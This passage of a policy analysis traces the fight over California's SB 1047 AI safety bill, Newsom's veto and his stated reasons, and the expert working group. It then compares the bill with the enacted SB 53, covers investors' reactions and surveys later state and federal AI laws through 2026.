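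Some of the investors' complaints led to improvements in the bill or were at least addressed in its final text. Ramaswamy had warned that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public-records requests, and the final bill exempted both the protocols and the audit reports from such requests. Daniel Jeffries, the head of a small AI company, told Fortune (2024) that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". The bill kept an appointed board, but its safety guidance to developers would have been voluntary. Franklin's objection to a patchwork of state and federal rules was as valid in September as in August.

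### Startups and technologists who backed the bill

Not all startups agreed with their investors. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, supported the bill because it builds on other companies' models. It argued in its letter that leaving the safety of those models entirely to the businesses that use them would be "unrealistic and crippling". The bill's sponsors also listed the AI startups Imbue and Magic.Dev among its supporters, according to the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. The startup advocacy group Engine accepted that the amendments had improved the bill but still expected it to do startups more harm than good.

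Researchers were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, signed the *Open Letter* against it. On 9 September, employees of leading AI companies, more than 120 by the sponsors' count, published a statement of support. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that they considered it "feasible and appropriate" for their employers to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm. Their view is useful evidence on whether large labs could do the testing, since some of them would have had to do it, but it is weak evidence on the cost to a smaller company.

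Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year over its approach to safety, predicted that if the bill passed, the damage to AI progress its critics feared "will fail to materialize". Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

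## The veto and the laws that followed, August 2024 to December 2026

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16. The Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, as Bustamante records for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Legislators did not try to override the veto, which would have required a two-thirds vote in each house. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes that requirement as a major hurdle. The bill had passed the Senate with more than the 27 votes needed for an override there, but its Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

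### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by the danger they posed. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted any such law to rest on better evidence of how AI capabilities were developing.

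The point about small models had some merit. If a model that cost less than $100 million to train had proved dangerous, legislators would have had to pass another law to cover it. But they could have addressed this by adding cheaper models to the bill, so it was a poor reason to leave expensive ones unregulated.

His point about settings applies to some harms better than others. Whether software that screens job applicants does harm depends largely on how employers use it. Terrorists, however, do not follow rules about use. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side of the story from anonymous sources, doubted that al-Qaeda would obey such rules. The bill also took account of risk at release, since a developer could have released a model of any size unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

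Newsom adopted almost none of the investors' arguments. They had said that the bill would burden startups, discourage open-weight releases and make developers liable for other people's crimes. He did not mention startups, open models or liability, and came closest to the investors when he warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. He rejected their complaint about a patchwork of state and federal rules, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted severe consequences for "bad actors", but did not say whether that included careless developers.

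This reasoning would justify wider regulation than SB 1047. A law based on sensitive data and critical decisions would cover many companies that the bill did not, such as Harvey, the legal-software company that Guo backed. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody really opposed the bill for doing too little about small models, and that may be right. Some opponents did want the law to govern uses of AI instead of its development, but they generally wanted lighter rules, while Newsom's message could be read as asking for stricter ones.

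### What moved him

Newsom's public remarks that September are some of the best evidence of his motives. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that California dominated AI and that "signing the wrong bills" over a few years could profoundly damage its competitive strength. meetrajeshwar's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a blog's repost of a Politico article, reports the remark. It is a general version of the investors' economic argument, and Newsom put it more bluntly than in his veto message.

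Newsom also described listening backstage at Salesforce's conference while two AI leaders argued for and against the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he said the decision on such a bill depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. This suggests he was undecided, although governors often have reasons to sound persuadable. Politico described the veto as one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

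Supporters of the bill often blamed the veto on Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor who opposed the bill. Conway gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times. Astral Codex Ten puts the gift at $200,000 and infers that Newsom owed Conway favors. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" against the bill. None of these accounts describes a conversation between Conway and Newsom about the bill before the veto. Conway may well have called Newsom, but he had also supported Wiener in the past, and a donation made three years earlier is weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill.

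Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Governor Newsom, as a lobbyist, but not what Kinney said to him. Facebook and Google also lobbied, together spending nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, sent Newsom a letter opposing the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "are still in their infancy". They also thought the bill focused on hypothetical extremes and neglected harms such as deepfakes and disinformation.

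Newsom's message is closer to this letter than to anything Andreessen Horowitz wrote. He too called the technology "still in its infancy", asked for evidence and pointed to bills he had signed on known harms. The letter may not have persuaded him, since his staff could have reached the same view on their own. According to an opinion piece in The Guardian, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the letter, so the investors may still have had some indirect influence.

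Fortune (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and an ally of Newsom, also urged him not to sign the bill. The Guardian piece says her public statement "probably" killed it. Politico reports a widespread belief that she wanted to weaken Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Her opposition is well documented, but her motive and her effect on Newsom are inferences.

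Publicly known facts are enough to explain the veto. Newsom had long been friendly to the technology industry, whose fortunes drive much of the state's income-tax revenue, and he had already vetoed two bills to restrict driverless trucks. In KQED's *California Blinks*, political scientist Thad Kousser suggested that officials who could not judge the technical dispute may also have thought a veto safer. The bill's supporters lobbied hard too, and more than 125 actors, producers and other entertainment figures asked Newsom to sign it. The evidence supports the conclusion that organized opposition made a veto more attractive, but it does not establish which opponent mattered most.

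### Wiener's response and the working group

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of powerful companies, whose voluntary safety promises nobody could enforce. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed those criticisms while the bill could still be amended. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. If so, Newsom passed up a chance to fix the problems he later cited.

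On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help lead work on new safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The choice of Li angered supporters of SB 1047 because she had campaigned against it and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, doubted that anything meaningful would result.

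Olle was too pessimistic. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It endorsed no bill, but found that evidence of AI's potential to help novices build weapons had grown since its March draft. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

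### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener described SB 53 as a law about transparency rather than liability, according to Nolan's *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025). The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, no cost floor |
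| Smaller companies | Full duties if their model is covered | Lighter duties up to $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet the bill's requirements; reasonable care required | Large developers publish and follow their own |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed; developer publishes a report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop copies it controls | No requirement |
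| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors' staff on covered models | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Cloud providers | Must check large customers | No requirement |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

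The two bills differ most on liability. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought damages and injunctions against careless developers. SB 53 fines large developers for failing to publish required documents, misleading the public, not reporting incidents or breaking their own safety plans. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has complied. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

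Someone injured by a careless developer can still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The published plans might help their case, since a court could compare what a company promised with what it did. But the state's own penalties are small. For a model that cost $210 million in computing, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, compared with $21 million under SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The same amendments that lowered the fine also removed independent audits and protections for contractors.

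SB 53 also defines catastrophe more narrowly. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while SB 1047's damage threshold was $500 million. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, so an attack by a human hacker following a model's precise instructions would not count. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if it hit critical infrastructure and did enough harm.

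SB 53 reaches further than SB 1047 in one respect, because it has no minimum training cost. If the price of computing fell from $2 to $0.40 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $28 million instead of $139 million. A startup that did such a run would have been exempt from SB 1047 but would be a "frontier developer" under SB 53.

But its duties would be light. With each new model, it would have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. The $1 million fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model is probably not a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

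Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, regardless of whether they are used in high-risk settings. Thezvi had already argued in 2024 that Newsom's stated reasons were not his real ones. A more charitable explanation is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are mild, and that by 2025 Newsom had the expert report he had asked for. The law also requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year. Either way, the main difference between the two bills is how much they require of developers.

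### How investors received SB 53

Andreessen Horowitz still objected. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups" and would entrench the largest companies. According to Industry Insider — California, he told Reuters that the biggest danger was the precedent, which could lead to 50 different state regimes that startups could not afford to follow. The argument about precedent would apply to almost any state AI law, even a mild one.

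Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the law's sponsors, called the worries about startups "overblown". He told Nolan that the law applied only to companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That roughly described the leading companies in 2025, but the law sets no minimum training cost. He made a better point, that most of the law's duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

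Most other investors were quieter than in 2024, and Axios (2025) found that venture investors had little to say about SB 53. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step", and Anthropic endorsed it. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Chamber had criticized SB 1047 much more harshly. In its veto request, California Chamber of Commerce (2024), it warned of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". That misdescribed the bill, which was based on reasonable care, but liability was a real feature of it, and SB 53 gave investors much less liability to fear.

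### Later laws, and whether the predictions held

New York adopted a similar transparency law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, taking up the objection investors had made since 2024 that such laws would create a patchwork of rules. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, reviving an idea legislators had dropped from SB 53. Proposals from November 2026 go further, with emergency shutdowns and monitors inside AI labs.

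No known study has examined whether SB 53 has hurt startups or discouraged open-weight releases since it took effect in January 2026. Even a careful study finding no harm would be weak evidence about the effects SB 1047 would have had. Investors had predicted that SB 1047's duty of care and limit on release would make developers withhold open models for fear of being blamed for what strangers did with them, and SB 53 contains neither provision. They had also predicted heavy compliance costs for startups, but SB 53 requires little of small companies. The leading developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law changed less for them too.

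Evidence of harm would be more informative but hard to obtain, because the same outcomes can have other causes. A developer might stop releasing open weights to protect its revenue, and a startup might fail because computing is expensive or a larger competitor copies its product. But if a company could show that SB 53 had made it withhold a model, the investors' warnings about SB 1047 would look considerably stronger, because that bill would have given the company much more to fear.
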